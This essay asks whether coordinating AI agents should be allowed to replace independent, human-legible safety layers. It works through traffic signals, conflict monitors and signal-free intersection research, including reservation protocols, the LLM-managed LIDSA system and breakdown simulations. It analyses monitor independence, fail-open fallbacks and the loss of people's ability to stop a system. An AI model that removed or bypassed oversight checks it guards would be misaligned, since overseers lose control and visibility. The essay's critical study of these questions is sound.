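# Should Coordinating AI Agents Be Allowed to Remove Independent, Human-Legible Safety Layers?

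## Traffic signals as a safety layer, and what would replace them

A signal-free intersection is a road junction where automated vehicles settle the order of crossing by exchanging messages, without traffic lights, stop signs or fixed rules of priority. Computer scientists were designing such junctions by the 2000s, mainly to save the time that vehicles lose at red lights. As long as drivers obey them, traffic lights also keep crossing streams of traffic apart, even when drivers fail to notice one another. No vehicle controls the lights, and anyone on the street can read them. Removing them removes this protection along with the delay. Organizations that run groups of software agents face a related choice, since agents that coordinate well among themselves could replace approval steps, fixed limits and other outside checks.

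### How a signalized intersection prevents collisions

The engineer Hillhouse (2019), in *How Do Traffic Signals Work?*, counts eight vehicle movements and four pedestrian ones at an ordinary four-way junction. Traffic engineers group movements that can safely run together, such as left turns from opposite directions, into phases. A controller, a small computer in a roadside cabinet, sets which phase has green and for how long. The Oregon Department of Transportation's *Traffic-Signal Design Manual* (2026) describes a standard arrangement of eight phases in two "rings". Each ring runs one phase at a time, so two phases can have green together. A "barrier" divides the phases of one street from those of the other, and both rings must cross it at the same time, so a main-street green cannot overlap a side-street green.

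Some traffic signals follow a preset schedule. Others are "actuated", meaning that detectors in or above the road register waiting traffic and the controller lengthens, shortens or skips phases in response. According to the *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an older guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, a broken detector normally reports waiting traffic continuously, so its phase gets the maximum green time in every cycle. Drivers on the other street wait longer than they should, but the two streets still get green at different times.

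The dangerous moment is the change from one phase to the next, when some vehicles are too close to stop and others are still inside the junction. Yellow time deals with the vehicles that are approaching, and a red clearance time, during which the next phase also stays red, lets the junction empty. The FHWA manual gives this formula for the two together, in seconds:

change period = [t + 1.47v / (2(a + 32.2g))] + [(W + L) / 1.47v]

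The first bracket is the yellow and the second is the red clearance. The approach speed in miles per hour is v (the factor 1.47 converts it to feet per second), t is the driver's reaction time, a is the braking rate, g is the gradient, W is the width of the junction in feet and L is the length of a vehicle. Engineers commonly take t as 1 second, a as 10 feet per second squared and L as 20 feet. On a level road at 30 mph, the yellow lasts 3.2 seconds. A 4 percent downhill slope adds 0.4 seconds, and a junction 70 feet wide needs 2.0 seconds of red clearance, for a total of 5.6 seconds.

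Only one of those 5.6 seconds allows for human reaction time. The rest covers braking and the time a vehicle takes to cross the junction. An automated vehicle needs time for both, although it could brake harder than a person would find comfortable. Signal-free designs save more time by letting vehicles reserve small patches of the junction for short moments, so no vehicle has to wait for the whole junction to empty.

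The safety benefit of yellow intervals is fairly clear. FHWA credits appropriately timed ones with 36 to 50 percent less red-light running, 8 to 14 percent fewer crashes and 12 percent fewer injury crashes. The evidence for red clearance is weaker. The FHWA timing manual cites studies that found a significant drop in right-angle crashes after engineers introduced it, but also a long-term study for Minnesota's transportation department in which the benefit lasted about a year. An argument for keeping signals should therefore rely more on yellow intervals than on red clearance.

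Wisconsin DOT's edition of the national signal rules prohibits varying the length of the yellow from cycle to cycle within a timing plan and, with narrow exceptions, prohibits the controller from shortening the red clearance. It does let the controller add to the safety margin in real time by extending the red clearance when a detector predicts that an approaching vehicle will run the red light.

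### The conflict monitor

This assumes that the lamps show what the engineers intended. A software fault could produce two conflicting greens, and so could a faulty load switch, the component that switches a lamp's mains power on and off in response to the controller's low-voltage output. Signal cabinets therefore contain a conflict monitor, separate hardware that checks the circuits feeding the lamps and forces the signal to flash if conflicting directions are green at the same time.

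The monitor relies on a fixed table of which signals at the junction may run together. In the standard Oregon model, the table is a card with one diode for each of the 120 possible pairs of 16 channels. Each channel corresponds to a vehicle or pedestrian phase. The card arrives with every diode in place, so every pair counts as a conflict until the designer has the diodes removed for the pairs that may run together. State engineers then review the card. If the designer overlooks a harmless pair, the signal goes into flash unnecessarily, which is a nuisance. The monitor would permit a dangerous pair only if somebody removed the wrong diode.

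Oregon's monitors check green, walk and flashing yellow arrow for conflicts, because these indications let people proceed. They do not check red or ordinary yellow, because a false instruction to stop should not send anyone into the path of a vehicle that has green. Monitors also check the controller itself for faults. The *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*, an older engineering reference, lists clearance times that are too short or missing, voltages out of range, and the loss of the regular signal that a working controller sends to show it is running. Any of these can make the monitor override the controller and set all the lamps flashing red.

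Drivers treat flashing red as a stop sign, so traffic slows but can still move. This is fail-safe behaviour because the system restricts action when it fails, whereas a fail-open system would let action continue. Wisconsin requires a flasher mechanism that is independent of the rest of the system, a manual switch to start it, and flashing that continues even if a technician removes the controller, the monitor or both. When a malfunction triggers flashing, Texas guidance in TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* recommends red on every approach.

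The monitor compares electrical outputs and has no information about vehicles, so it cannot stop a driver who runs a red light. It is a separate unit, and Washington State's transportation department, WSDOT (2024), has technicians remove it from the cabinet and test it alone against simulated conflicts and voltage failures. But it is not fully independent of the controller. Designers derive the monitor's diode card from the same phase diagram that governs the controller, so a mistake in the diagram can affect both. The two units also share a cabinet, which an intruder may open. In one newer type of cabinet, according to the U.S. Access Board, the monitor exchanges data with the controller, which lets it check more but also creates a link between the two.

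### V2X and the two forms of agent coordination

V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks. It can work alongside existing traffic lights. A signal can broadcast its current phase and the time left in it, and a car can show this on a screen or use it to plan its speed.

When a vehicle gets signal information from both a broadcast and the lights themselves, the two may disagree. *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring*, a process description from the traffic technology company Iteris, describes a check that compares the broadcast with the displayed lights. If they don't match, the signal starts flashing and the broadcast stops. Florida DOT's *conflict monitor status*, an entry in the state's plan for connected roads, describes a similar check and likens it to the conflict monitor in a signal cabinet. The choice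 of flash colors is unsettled. Iteris has all sides flash yellow, which tells everyone to proceed with caution, whereas Texas recommends all red and Wisconsin forbids flashing yellow on conflicting approaches.

Agent coordination goes further by using the messages themselves to determine who crosses when. In one form, a computer at the junction, called the intersection manager, grants or refuses each vehicle's request to cross. Dresner and Stone (2008) developed this form in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, in which vehicles "call ahead" for a reservation. In the other form, vehicles broadcast their positions, speeds and intended paths to one another, and each applies the same rule to work out the order. This removes the single computer whose failure would stop the junction, but it requires every vehicle to have the same list of vehicles present. If two vehicles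 have different lists, each may calculate that it goes first.

The argument for replacing traffic signals starts from the human limits they were designed around. Bright signs, following distances and the gaps between greens all compensate for slow or inattentive people, and Dresner and Stone argue that it will make no sense to keep such a mechanism once most vehicles drive themselves. Their complaint is about delay rather than safety. By their account, lights and stop signs meet every requirement they set for a good system except efficiency, and crashes at signals are rarely the fault of the signal.

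Their own design has to match that safety record. Vehicles that follow the protocol should never collide in the junction, barring gross malfunction or extraordinary events, and a lost message may delay someone but must not cause a crash. No vehicle may enter without a reservation, so one that gets no reply waits. On paper this is fail-safe, like the diode card, but it is not legible. A vehicle doesn't need to understand the manager's policy, just as the guest in the hotel comparison doesn't need to understand how the hotel decides, and a pedestrian at the kerb doesn't receive the manager's answer at all.

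### Two properties that come apart

A safety layer is a device, rule or procedure that prevents or limits harm when another part of the system fails. A traffic light is a safety layer against drivers' errors of judgement, and the conflict monitor is a safety layer against faults in the traffic light.

A layer is *independent* if it does not share the software, data, communication links or incentives of what it guards, so that one fault is unlikely to defeat both. Independence is a matter of degree, as the conflict monitor shows. A layer is *human-legible* if an ordinary person can perceive its state, understand what it means and act on it without special equipment. Traffic engineers have long treated something close to legibility as a design requirement. FHWA's *MUTCD* (2023), the national manual on traffic control devices, says a device should command attention, "convey a clear, simple meaning"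 and leave adequate time to respond. It also favors uniform devices because road users, police and courts then interpret them the same way. The manual now includes driving automation systems among the users of signs and signals, so a signal can serve as a common reference for people and machines.

Since traffic lights have both properties, it is easy to assume that the two belong together. They do not.

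| Safety layer | Independent? | Human-legible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Yes | Yes | It runs on its own equipment, and everyone at the junction can see it |
| Hardware collision monitor with its own sensor and brake circuit | Yes | No | It can act when the driving software fails, but nobody outside can see its state |
| Dashboard fed by the system it is meant to check | No | Yes | Anyone can read it, but it repeats that system's errors |
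| Private messages in which agents check one another's plans | No | No | The agents share links and often software, and people cannot follow the exchange |

The dashboard is probably the most dangerous of these because it can mislead. If the driving software misses a cyclist, a display that relies on the same software shows an empty road, which makes a supervisor more confident without providing any new information. The hardware monitor may well prevent the crash, but it gives the cyclist no way of knowing whether it is safe to set off.

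In a traffic signal cabinet, an independent safety layer triggers a human-legible one. Nobody on the street can see the conflict monitor at work, but it triggers a flashing red light, which works only because drivers know what flashing red means. An independent layer that hands control back to people depends on a legible layer to do so.

### What "removing the signal" can mean

Proposals to remove signals run together at least four changes, and a road authority could make any of them without the others.

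A replacement system could remove the signal lamp and send permission to cross by radio, while separate hardware still blocked unsafe permissions. Vehicles with the right equipment might be unaffected, but people without it would be worse off, as would anyone who later had to establish who had the right of way. A pedestrian walking at 3.5 feet per second needs about 17 seconds to cross a 60-foot road, and she relies on the walk signal to know she has enough time.

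Replacing signals could remove the fixed rule that a simple monitor checks. A table of forbidden pairs works because a signal never gives two crossing streams a green light at the same time. A signal-free intersection saves time by letting crossing streams run together, provided that no two vehicles occupy the same patch at once. A diode card cannot check that condition, so an independent monitor would have to track where the vehicles are and predict when they will arrive, preferably using its own sensors. It would be far more complicated than the monitor it replaced.

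It could remove the separate hardware and run the conflict check as a routine inside the controller. The lights would still show the same colours in the same order, so passers-by could not tell that a single software fault could now make both the signal and the conflict check fail.

Replacing traffic signals could also remove people's ability to stop the system. Today a technician or police officer can use a switch to set a junction's signals to flash. An intersection manager could keep such a switch even if the street had no lamps. But people could lose that control even at a junction with lamps, if only the companies running the vehicles could stop them.

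Four positions on these changes follow. The first is to remove signals once agent coordination has proved safer. The second is to keep them always, because no test can cover every failure and people must be able to see who may go. The third is to replace them with a machine layer that is independent of the agents but not legible to people. The fourth is to let agents coordinate for speed within limits that a separate, visible layer enforces.

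## Simulations of intersections run by vehicle coordination

The case for removing traffic signals rests mostly on computer simulations. Signals delay vehicles and limit a junction to much less traffic than the roads feeding it can carry. Dresner and Stone also make a safety argument, reporting that 25 to 45 percent of all collisions happen at intersections and that the top three causes of deaths in collisions are alcohol, speeding and running red lights. Properly programmed vehicles would eliminate all three. If automation removes most of the human errors that signals guard against, signals would still delay traffic but prevent far fewer collisions.

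Supporters can also argue that removing traffic lights need not be permanent. A reservation system can imitate a traffic light by assigning each requesting vehicle the next period when an ordinary signal would have been green. A road authority could therefore return to fixed phases by changing the software, though drivers without radios would still need signal lights. The gains may also extend beyond the junction. In *On the Capacity of Future Lane-Free Urban Infrastructure*, Malcolm and Bogenberger (2026) calculated that a street of the same width could carry more traffic if automated vehicles ignored lanes, assuming they can drive side by side with gaps of 10 centimetres.

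### The reservation protocol

In Dresner and Stone's design, a vehicle first sends a Request to the intersection manager. The message has 15 fields, which cover the vehicle's identity, arrival time, lane, speed, intended turn, size, limits on acceleration, braking and steering, and whether it is an emergency vehicle. The manager needs the physical details because it works out the vehicle's path through the junction itself.

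If the path is free, the manager replies with Confirm. This message sets the arrival time and speed, how early or late the vehicle may be, and the accelerations it must follow inside the junction. It also guarantees that no cross traffic will interfere with a vehicle that keeps to these terms. The terms may differ from the vehicle's request, but they still apply unless the vehicle cancels. If the path is not free, the manager sends Reject, and the vehicle slows down and tries again. To limit repeated requests, the manager ignores that vehicle for half a second or for half the time left until its planned arrival, whichever is shorter.

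A vehicle that can no longer arrive on time sends Cancel, which frees the space. One that could arrive earlier sends Change-Request and keeps its old reservation unless the manager approves a new one. After crossing, the vehicle sends Done, and the manager deletes the record. The manager acknowledges Cancel and Done. If a Cancel is lost, the only effect is that the manager holds space nobody uses. Another message, Emergency-Stop, is for crashes, which could otherwise spread as the vehicles behind kept to their reservations.

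The manager handles requests first come, first served. It divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the requesting vehicle's journey, recording which tiles the vehicle would occupy at each moment. It runs the simulation first with the vehicle accelerating as hard as it can, then at constant speed. A simulation fails if another vehicle has already reserved any of those tiles for the same moment. If both simulations fail, the manager rejects the request.

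In a simple example, a junction 10 metres square has one lane in each direction and is divided into four tiles, each 5 metres across. Car A heads north through the south-east tile and then the north-east one. Car B heads east through the south-west tile and then the south-east one. Both cars are 5 metres long and cross at a steady 10 metres per second. Each car occupies a tile for 1 second, from when its front bumper enters until its rear bumper leaves, and reaches its second tile half a second after its first.

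| Request | South-west tile | South-east tile | North-east tile | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, arriving at 10.0 s | – | 10.0–11.0 s | 10.5–11.5 s | Confirm |
| Car B, arriving at 10.2 s | 10.2–11.2 s | 10.7–11.7 s | – | Reject |
| Car B, arriving at 10.8 s | 10.8–11.8 s | 11.3–12.3 s | – | Confirm |

Car A sends its request first and gets its tiles. Car B's first request fails because both cars would need the south-east tile between 10.7 and 11.0 seconds. Under its second request, B would enter that tile 0.3 seconds after A had left it, which is enough if the manager requires a gap of, say, 0.25 seconds. B's total delay is 0.6 seconds. With a signal, the timing formula given earlier would put a little over 4 seconds of yellow and red clearance between the two streams at this size and speed.

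To allow those 0.3 seconds, the design sets aside vehicles' own sensors, a safety layer largely independent of the manager, at the most dangerous point on the road. Outside the junction, an automated vehicle brakes when its sensors show that it is too close to another. Inside, Dresner and Stone have vehicles follow the manager's instructions instead, because the manager deliberately arranges "close calls" that would look like imminent collisions to a vehicle's sensors. Larger gaps would let vehicles react normally, but much of the time saved comes from keeping the gaps small. The manager does require a full following gap, such as one second, on the tiles at the edge of the grid, so that a fast vehicle doesn't leave the junction right behind a slow one.

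### How much delay reservations save

Dresner and Stone reported the first results in 2004 in *Multiagent Traffic Management*. Reservations performed "two to three hundred times better" than traffic lights in a simulation where vehicles could not turn. By 2008 the simulation included turning, three lanes in each direction and a grid of 24 by 24 tiles, and the average delay still peaked at about 0.35 seconds.

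Ratios like "three hundred times" can depend partly on how long the simulation runs. Once vehicles arrive faster than a signal can serve them, the queue grows until the simulation ends or the simulated road is full. In one of the 2008 comparisons, lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds were all past their capacity at the heaviest traffic tested, while a four-tile reservation system added less than a tenth of a second of delay per vehicle.

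The 2004 paper contains a more useful yardstick, a lower bound on the delay at a fixed signal. If the cycle lasts P seconds and the light is green for a fraction α of it, then a fraction α of vehicles arrive on green and lose nothing. The others wait half of the red period on average, which gives

minimum average delay = ½(1 − α)²P

A signal with a 30-second cycle that is green 45 percent of the time therefore delays vehicles by at least 4.5 seconds on average, even on a quiet road. A reservation system can reduce this delay almost to zero. Saving several seconds per vehicle at each junction is a real benefit, and a more credible one than an improvement by a factor of hundreds.

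Dresner and Stone also tested a version that keeps the lights for human drivers. The manager treats every tile that a driver with a green light could use as occupied, and it lets automated vehicles cross on red if they can reserve the remaining tiles. Average delay fell at each stage as automated vehicles replaced human-driven ones. But much of the improvement came only when fewer than a tenth of drivers were human, because the lights could then give green to a single lane at a time. Keeping lights that work well for many human drivers gives up much of the reduction in delay. Later proposals such as the white-phase signal also try to solve this problem.

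### Designs without a manager, and designs with slots

A computer at every junction is expensive, and most junctions are too quiet to justify one. In *Replacing the Stop Sign*, VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008) designed a protocol that needs no roadside equipment. Each vehicle within 75 metres of the junction repeatedly broadcasts a Claim, which gives its lane, its turn, when it will enter and leave, and whether it has stopped at the junction. A vehicle must broadcast its Claim for at least 0.4 seconds before entering, and it withdraws a Claim by broadcasting Cancel.

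Every vehicle applies the same rules to the claims it receives. A stopped vehicle's claim has priority over a moving vehicle's. Between two moving vehicles whose paths and times conflict, the one that will leave the junction earlier has priority. Between two stopped vehicles, the one on the right has priority, as at a four-way stop. Any remaining ties go to a vehicle that is not turning, and then to the lower identification number. The vehicle without priority chooses a later time and broadcasts a new claim.

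Under these rules, car B in the earlier example would be delayed by 1.3 seconds instead of 0.6. The protocol treats crossing paths as conflicting for as long as either car is in the junction, so B could not enter until A had left at 11.5 seconds.

In simulations of a small junction with one lane each way, delay under the protocol was close to zero below 0.2 vehicles per second, compared with about 3 seconds at a four-way stop and 18 seconds at a traffic light. Traffic began to back up at about 0.4 vehicles per second, and VanMiddlesworth and colleagues recommend a managed junction beyond that level. The traffic light's figure depends on an unusual design that gave each of the four directions 10 seconds of green and 3 of yellow in turn. This makes a 52-second cycle, with an average delay of at least 17 seconds. If opposite directions shared a green, the cycle would be 26 seconds and the minimum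 average delay about 5, although drivers turning left would have to wait for gaps. The four-way stop is a fairer comparison, and it is what the protocol was designed to replace.

The managerless design is fail-open. A vehicle that receives no claims concludes that the junction is free and goes, whereas one that needed a reservation would wait. The design still tolerated moderate message loss because vehicles repeat their broadcasts. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues saw no collisions when fewer than 40 percent of messages were lost. Collisions occurred in 5 of 1,200 half-hour runs when between 40 and 60 percent were lost, and in 7 of 200 runs at 70 percent.

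Later protocols of this kind made better use of the space. The review *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) describes one that lets a lower-priority vehicle pass through a contested cell if it can clear the cell before the higher-priority vehicle arrives. The review reports that this protocol improved overall performance by more than 85 percent over common traffic-light models.

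*Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems* (Tachet, Santi and colleagues, 2016) uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, because most earlier evidence came from simulations. In its slot-based designs, vehicles adjust their speed on the approach so that each arrives in a gap in the crossing traffic. Letting vehicles through one at a time in order of arrival works well when traffic is light. But every switch from one stream to the other needs a safety gap, so in heavy traffic it is more efficient to let several vehicles from the same road through together. Traffic signals also do this, with larger groups and longer gaps, so the advantage of coordination is likely to shrink as traffic grows.

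*Basic Simulation Environment for Highly Customized Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Kinematic Scenarios*, a later simulation of the slot method, found a bottleneck between 650 and 750 vehicles per hour in each lane. A lane with a green light for 30 of every 68 seconds can carry 794, by the usual estimate of 1,800 vehicles per hour of green. The comparison is rough because the layouts differ, but it gives no reason to expect that slots always carry more traffic than lights.

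### LIDSA: a language model as the manager

*LIDSA* (Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah, 2026) gave the manager's job to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025, chosen mainly for its speed. Vehicles declare their intended turn, their priority class and how much weight to give to saving energy. The model receives a description of the front vehicle on each approach with traffic, and assigns each approach one of three roles.

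CLEAR means the approach has priority and its vehicles may travel at the speed limit of 50 km/h. YIELD means its vehicles slow down to arrive after the conflicting traffic has gone. SHARE lets two conflicting approaches with similarly long queues both advance at reduced speed, so that neither waits forever. Emergency vehicles always have priority over conflicting traffic. In other conflicts, priority depends first on priority class, then on waiting time, then on queue length and delay.

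Fixed code, not the model, sets the speeds once a second, using the role and each vehicle's current distance from the stop line. For a yielding vehicle, the code divides this distance by the time until the other vehicle will have cleared the junction. If both vehicles are 100 metres away and the one with priority is travelling at 13.9 metres per second, that vehicle reaches the stop line in 7.2 seconds and needs about 1.2 more to cross, so the yielding vehicle gets a speed of 100 / 8.4, or 11.9 metres per second. The formula can include an extra safety margin, but Lakas and colleagues set it to zero in the reported experiments, so the yielding vehicle is supposed to reach the stop line exactly when the other one leaves the junction.

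A language model is too slow to consult for every vehicle, so the system queries it at most once every 30 seconds and saves each answer in a table to reuse when a similar situation arises. At medium load, the model answered about 19 queries in an hour, and the table supplied 98.8 percent of the assignments. A simple watchdog program also checks for vehicles with conflicting paths on the same tile. When it finds two, it limits the one that arrived later to 2 metres per second until the tile clears.

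Lakas and colleagues compared LIDSA with four other controllers in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. They ran each controller nine times, using three random seeds at each of three levels of traffic, for a total of 45 runs of one simulated hour each. Every run simulated a single isolated junction with one lane on each approach.

| Controller | Delay at low load (s) | Delay at medium load (s) | Delay near saturation (s) | Vehicles served, medium load | Vehicles served, near saturation |
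|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signal | 25.1 | 203.7 | 360.4 | 1,417 | 1,401 |
| Adaptive signal | 24.1 | 199.2 | 344.7 | 1,382 | 1,431 |
| Reservations | 15.1 | 87.2 | 287.0 | 1,733 | 1,707 |
| Speed advice from a virtual signal | 23.8 | 72.9 | 264.1 | 1,733 | 1,806 |
| LIDSA | 10.5 | 22.2 | 261.7 | 1,786 | 1,794 |

At medium load, LIDSA reduced delay by 89 percent compared with a fixed signal, from 203.7 to 22.2 seconds per vehicle. Near saturation, it reduced delay by 27 percent, and simple speed advice based on an imaginary signal did almost as well. Ambulances and buses got through within their delay limits about half the time at medium load, but 8 percent of the time near saturation.

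### Is the 89 percent a fair comparison?

The fixed signal in this test had a 68-second cycle with 30 seconds of green for each road. Traffic engineers estimate the delay at such a signal with a formula that extends the lower bound above to allow for queues:

uniform delay = P(1 − α)² / (2(1 − αX))

Here X is the traffic volume as a share of the signal's capacity, which Lakas and colleagues put at 0.63 for medium load. The result is 14.7 seconds. Random bunching of vehicles would add a few seconds, which would still leave the total far below the 203.7 seconds in the simulation.

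The likely reason is that the signal was already overloaded at "medium" load. The stated traffic flows at that load add up to about 1,800 vehicles an hour. A signal working at 63 percent of its capacity should serve nearly all of them, but this one served 1,417, and it served about the same number, 1,401, when far more traffic arrived. Its real capacity in the simulation was therefore about 1,400 vehicles an hour, less than half of what the paper's capacity formula implies for four approaches. Left turns may be a cause, because with one lane per approach and no separate turning phase, a car waiting to turn left blocks everyone behind it.

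The low-load case, where the signal was not overloaded, allows a rough correction to the formula. The simulated delay there was 25.1 seconds, and the formula gives 11.9. The extra 13 seconds presumably reflect braking, slow turns and similar losses that the formula leaves out. Adding them to the medium-load estimate gives about 28 seconds for a signal that performed as its stated capacity suggests. LIDSA's delay of 22.2 seconds would be about a fifth shorter.

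The reservation system in the comparison also seems weak. It averaged 87.2 seconds of delay with about half a vehicle arriving per second, while Dresner and Stone's four-tile version added less than a tenth of a second with about one vehicle per second. Dresner and Stone's vehicles drove faster and could not turn, which explains some of the difference. But vehicles in the LIDSA test could request a reservation only within 60 metres of the junction, which left them little time to adjust their speed.

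Near saturation, the figures understate delay for every controller because the average covers only completed trips. The stated flows come to about 2,800 vehicles an hour, and no controller served more than 1,806. The four approach roads are each 600 metres long and could together hold at most 480 cars bumper to bumper, so several hundred vehicles must have been waiting to enter the simulated road when the hour ended.

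It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. The rules for assigning roles are deterministic, and Lakas and colleagues selected the model by testing how reliably it followed them (99.3 percent). Ordinary code could presumably follow the rules every time, but the researchers did not test such a version, so the gain might come entirely from the long approach zone and the speed formula. At medium load, the saved table held about 19 situations, few enough for a person to check before use, as Oregon's engineers check the diode card in a signal cabinet. But the system starts each run with an empty table and fills it as traffic arrives, so nobody reviews an assignment before vehicles act on it.

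### What LIDSA does when something goes wrong

If the language model fails to answer within 30 seconds, LIDSA assigns CLEAR to every approach near the junction, which permits conflicting streams to enter at 50 km/h. This is fail-open behaviour, the opposite of a signal cabinet that goes to flashing red. The fallback never operated in the nine runs, since the model usually answered in under 3 seconds, so it remains untested. Having all vehicles stop instead would be a simple change and would not have added any delay in these runs.

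The watchdog would then be the only protection, apart from any the vehicles have themselves. Lakas and colleagues correctly describe it as independent of the language model and the saved table. But it relies on the same vehicle positions as the rest of the system, so a wrong position could cause errors in both.

Its timing is a more serious weakness. It acts only after two vehicles are on the same tile, when they may already be colliding. It also checks only once a second. A car at the speed limit travels 13.9 metres in that time, and the conflict area is 12 metres across, so the car could cross it between two checks. Even if the conflict is detected promptly, a car braking at the simulation's rate of 4.5 metres per second squared needs 21 metres to slow from the speed limit to 2 metres per second.

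The watchdog is more likely to slow vehicles in time under SHARE. When two queues are equally long, each moves at 5.9 metres per second, and a vehicle needs only about 3.4 metres to slow to 2 metres per second. But SHARE sets speeds for two conflicting streams without setting the order in which their vehicles cross, so it may rely on the watchdog in normal operation and not just after an error.

None of this shows that vehicles collided. Lakas and colleagues measured traffic efficiency, queues, energy use and how well the system met vehicles' stated preferences. They did not report how many collisions or near misses occurred, or how often the watchdog stepped in. Frequent interventions would suggest that the assignments were often unsafe, while a number near zero would mean that the watchdog had hardly been tested. Even a record of no collisions would be weak evidence of safety, because LIDSA's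 nine runs contained about 12,900 completed crossings, enough to be 95 percent confident only that the collision rate was below about 1 in 4,300.

The simulation also had no pedestrians, cyclists or lost messages. Malcolm and Bogenberger note that most early research on automated intersections ignored pedestrians and cyclists, though more recent designs include them. Leaving them out of the LIDSA simulation affects the delay results as well as the safety results, because LIDSA's crossing area stays open to vehicles at all times and any pause for pedestrians would reduce the time it saves.

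### From one junction to a network

A method that works well at one junction may work badly across a city. In *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks*, Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016) acknowledge that reservation-based control outperforms optimized signals in many scenarios, but give theoretical and realistic examples in which signals do better. In his dissertation, Levin (2017) credits Patel with finding such problems in a simulation of the road network around Lamar Boulevard and 38th Street in Austin, Texas.

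First come, first served can increase total delay where a side street meets a busy road. Suppose that one car from the side street reserves first and delays a column of 20 cars on the main road by 0.6 seconds each, or 12 seconds in total. Holding the single car for 10 seconds would have caused less total delay, and a signal that favours the main road does roughly that. Signals along a road can also share a timing plan so that a column meets one green after another, though Dresner and Stone caution that such "green waves" tend to be short-lived in practice.

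Route choice can also cause problems. In Braess's paradox, adding capacity to one part of a network attracts so many drivers that everyone's journey takes longer. A faster junction could have the same effect if it draws traffic towards a bottleneck further on. Tests at a single isolated junction cannot detect this, and Lakas and colleagues list their use of a single junction as a limitation of their study.

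The problem may lie more in the request-and-reply protocol than in reservations themselves. *Conflict-point formulation of intersection control for autonomous vehicles* (Levin, 2017) argues that efficiency suffers when vehicles propose times and the manager can only accept or reject them. It proposes AIM*, a protocol in which the manager assigns the reservations. This could remove some of the inefficiency, but it also makes vehicles more dependent on a single program.

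### Trials with model cars

Physical tests are still small. Bae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, built a 1:15 model of a four-way junction at KAIST, a university in South Korea. A roadside computer gave cars priority in order of entry, predicted their paths over the next 3 seconds and slowed any car that would conflict with one ahead of it in the order. Five cars crossed at up to 0.5 metres per second without colliding.

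In another test, four automated cars shared the junction with one human-driven car. The human-driven car sent no messages, so the computer located it with a roadside lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. While the driver's route was uncertain, all the automated cars stopped and let the driver go first. This is fail-safe behaviour, but it would cause a lot of delay in traffic with many human drivers.

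The trial also shows how two sources of information can make up for each other's errors. At one point the lidar missed an automated car, which did no harm because the car was reporting its own position. The lidar also detected a car that did not exist, and a filter removed it. The filter discards any detection that is far from the last known position of a human-driven car. As Bae and colleagues describe it, this rule would also discard a real car when it first appeared, and they do not explain how the system avoids this. The automated cars' positions came from an indoor motion-capture system, which streets do not have. The team left delayed and lost messages to future work.

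*A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (Farina, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer trial with four 1:10 scale cars that located themselves with their own sensors. The cars drove around a figure-eight track at up to 1 metre per second, negotiating each crossing by radio with a central controller, and ran for more than an hour without a collision before a battery ran out. Each car's route was fixed in advance, so the trial tested the coordination and radio link more than the ability to handle surprises. According to the paper, full-size trials typically involve only two or three vehicles and a single crossing under tightly controlled conditions.

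In the trial, all four cars stopped if one could not complete its negotiation in time, a much more cautious fallback than LIDSA's. This happened rarely, usually because of a flat battery. Stopping every vehicle would be hard to accept on a busy road. The full version of the method instead has vehicles drive on under conventional right-of-way rules, which a signal-free intersection is supposed to make unnecessary.

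## Simulations of breakdowns and lost messages

Most of the simulations so far assume that vehicles cross exactly as planned. A vehicle that loses power halfway across is a serious problem at a signal-free intersection because it blocks tiles that the intersection manager has already reserved for other vehicles. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how their reservation system would handle such a breakdown. They expected mechanical faults and bad weather to become the main causes of collisions once automation removed driver error.

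### One vehicle stops dead

In each run, the simulator picked a random point inside the junction and stopped the first vehicle to cross either the north–south or the east–west line through it. It stayed there, and any vehicle that touched a crashed one stopped too. Dresner and Stone then counted crashed vehicles for 60 seconds. They chose heavy traffic, with ten vehicles arriving per second at a junction with six lanes on each of its four approaches. To serve that many vehicles, a signal would have to keep every lane green about five-sixths of the time, which is impossible when streams cross.

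The simulations compared a manager that did nothing about the breakdown, one that stopped granting reservations, and one that also broadcast the Emergency-Stop message. The table gives the average number of vehicles that crashed, including the one that broke down.

| Manager's response | 3 lanes | 6 lanes | 6 lanes, 5% human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 | 49.3 |
| Stops granting reservations | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.35 |
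| Also sends the emergency message, 60% of vehicles receive it | 1.89 | 2.69 | 1.98 |
| Also sends the emergency message, all vehicles receive it | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.50 |

In the six-lane simulations with no response to the breakdown, the rate of collisions did not slow until more than 70 vehicles had crashed, and vehicles were still colliding at the end of the minute. When the manager only stopped granting reservations, the average number of crashed vehicles fell to about 3.25, and no collision happened more than 15 seconds after the breakdown.

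This step works because a vehicle without a reservation has to wait outside the junction. Vehicles that already have reservations still drive in, since the manager has no reliable way to take a reservation back. In the simulation, it took about 3 seconds for the first vehicles to stop short of the junction, and until then the damage grew as fast as it did with no safeguards.

The emergency message is meant for those first seconds. It tells vehicles outside the intersection to stay out if they can still stop, and warns vehicles inside that a close call may now be a collision. Dresner and Stone considered making every vehicle brake at once, but decided against it because a vehicle that might otherwise have driven clear could stop in the middle and become an obstacle.

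They also estimated damage by adding up the squares of the vehicles' speeds at impact. By this measure, refusing new reservations reduced the damage more than 25-fold, and the emergency message roughly halved the remaining damage.

These improvements all depend on the manager finding out about the breakdown. In the main experiments the crashed vehicle reported itself immediately, as it might with a device like an airbag trigger. A vehicle with a broken radio could not send that report. The manager might notice that the vehicle had not sent its Done message, but Done is optional, and the manager could notice it was missing only after the vehicle should have left. When Dresner and Stone delayed detection, each second of delay did about as much harm as having 20 percent of vehicles miss the emergency message. With a 5-second delay, the message made almost no difference.

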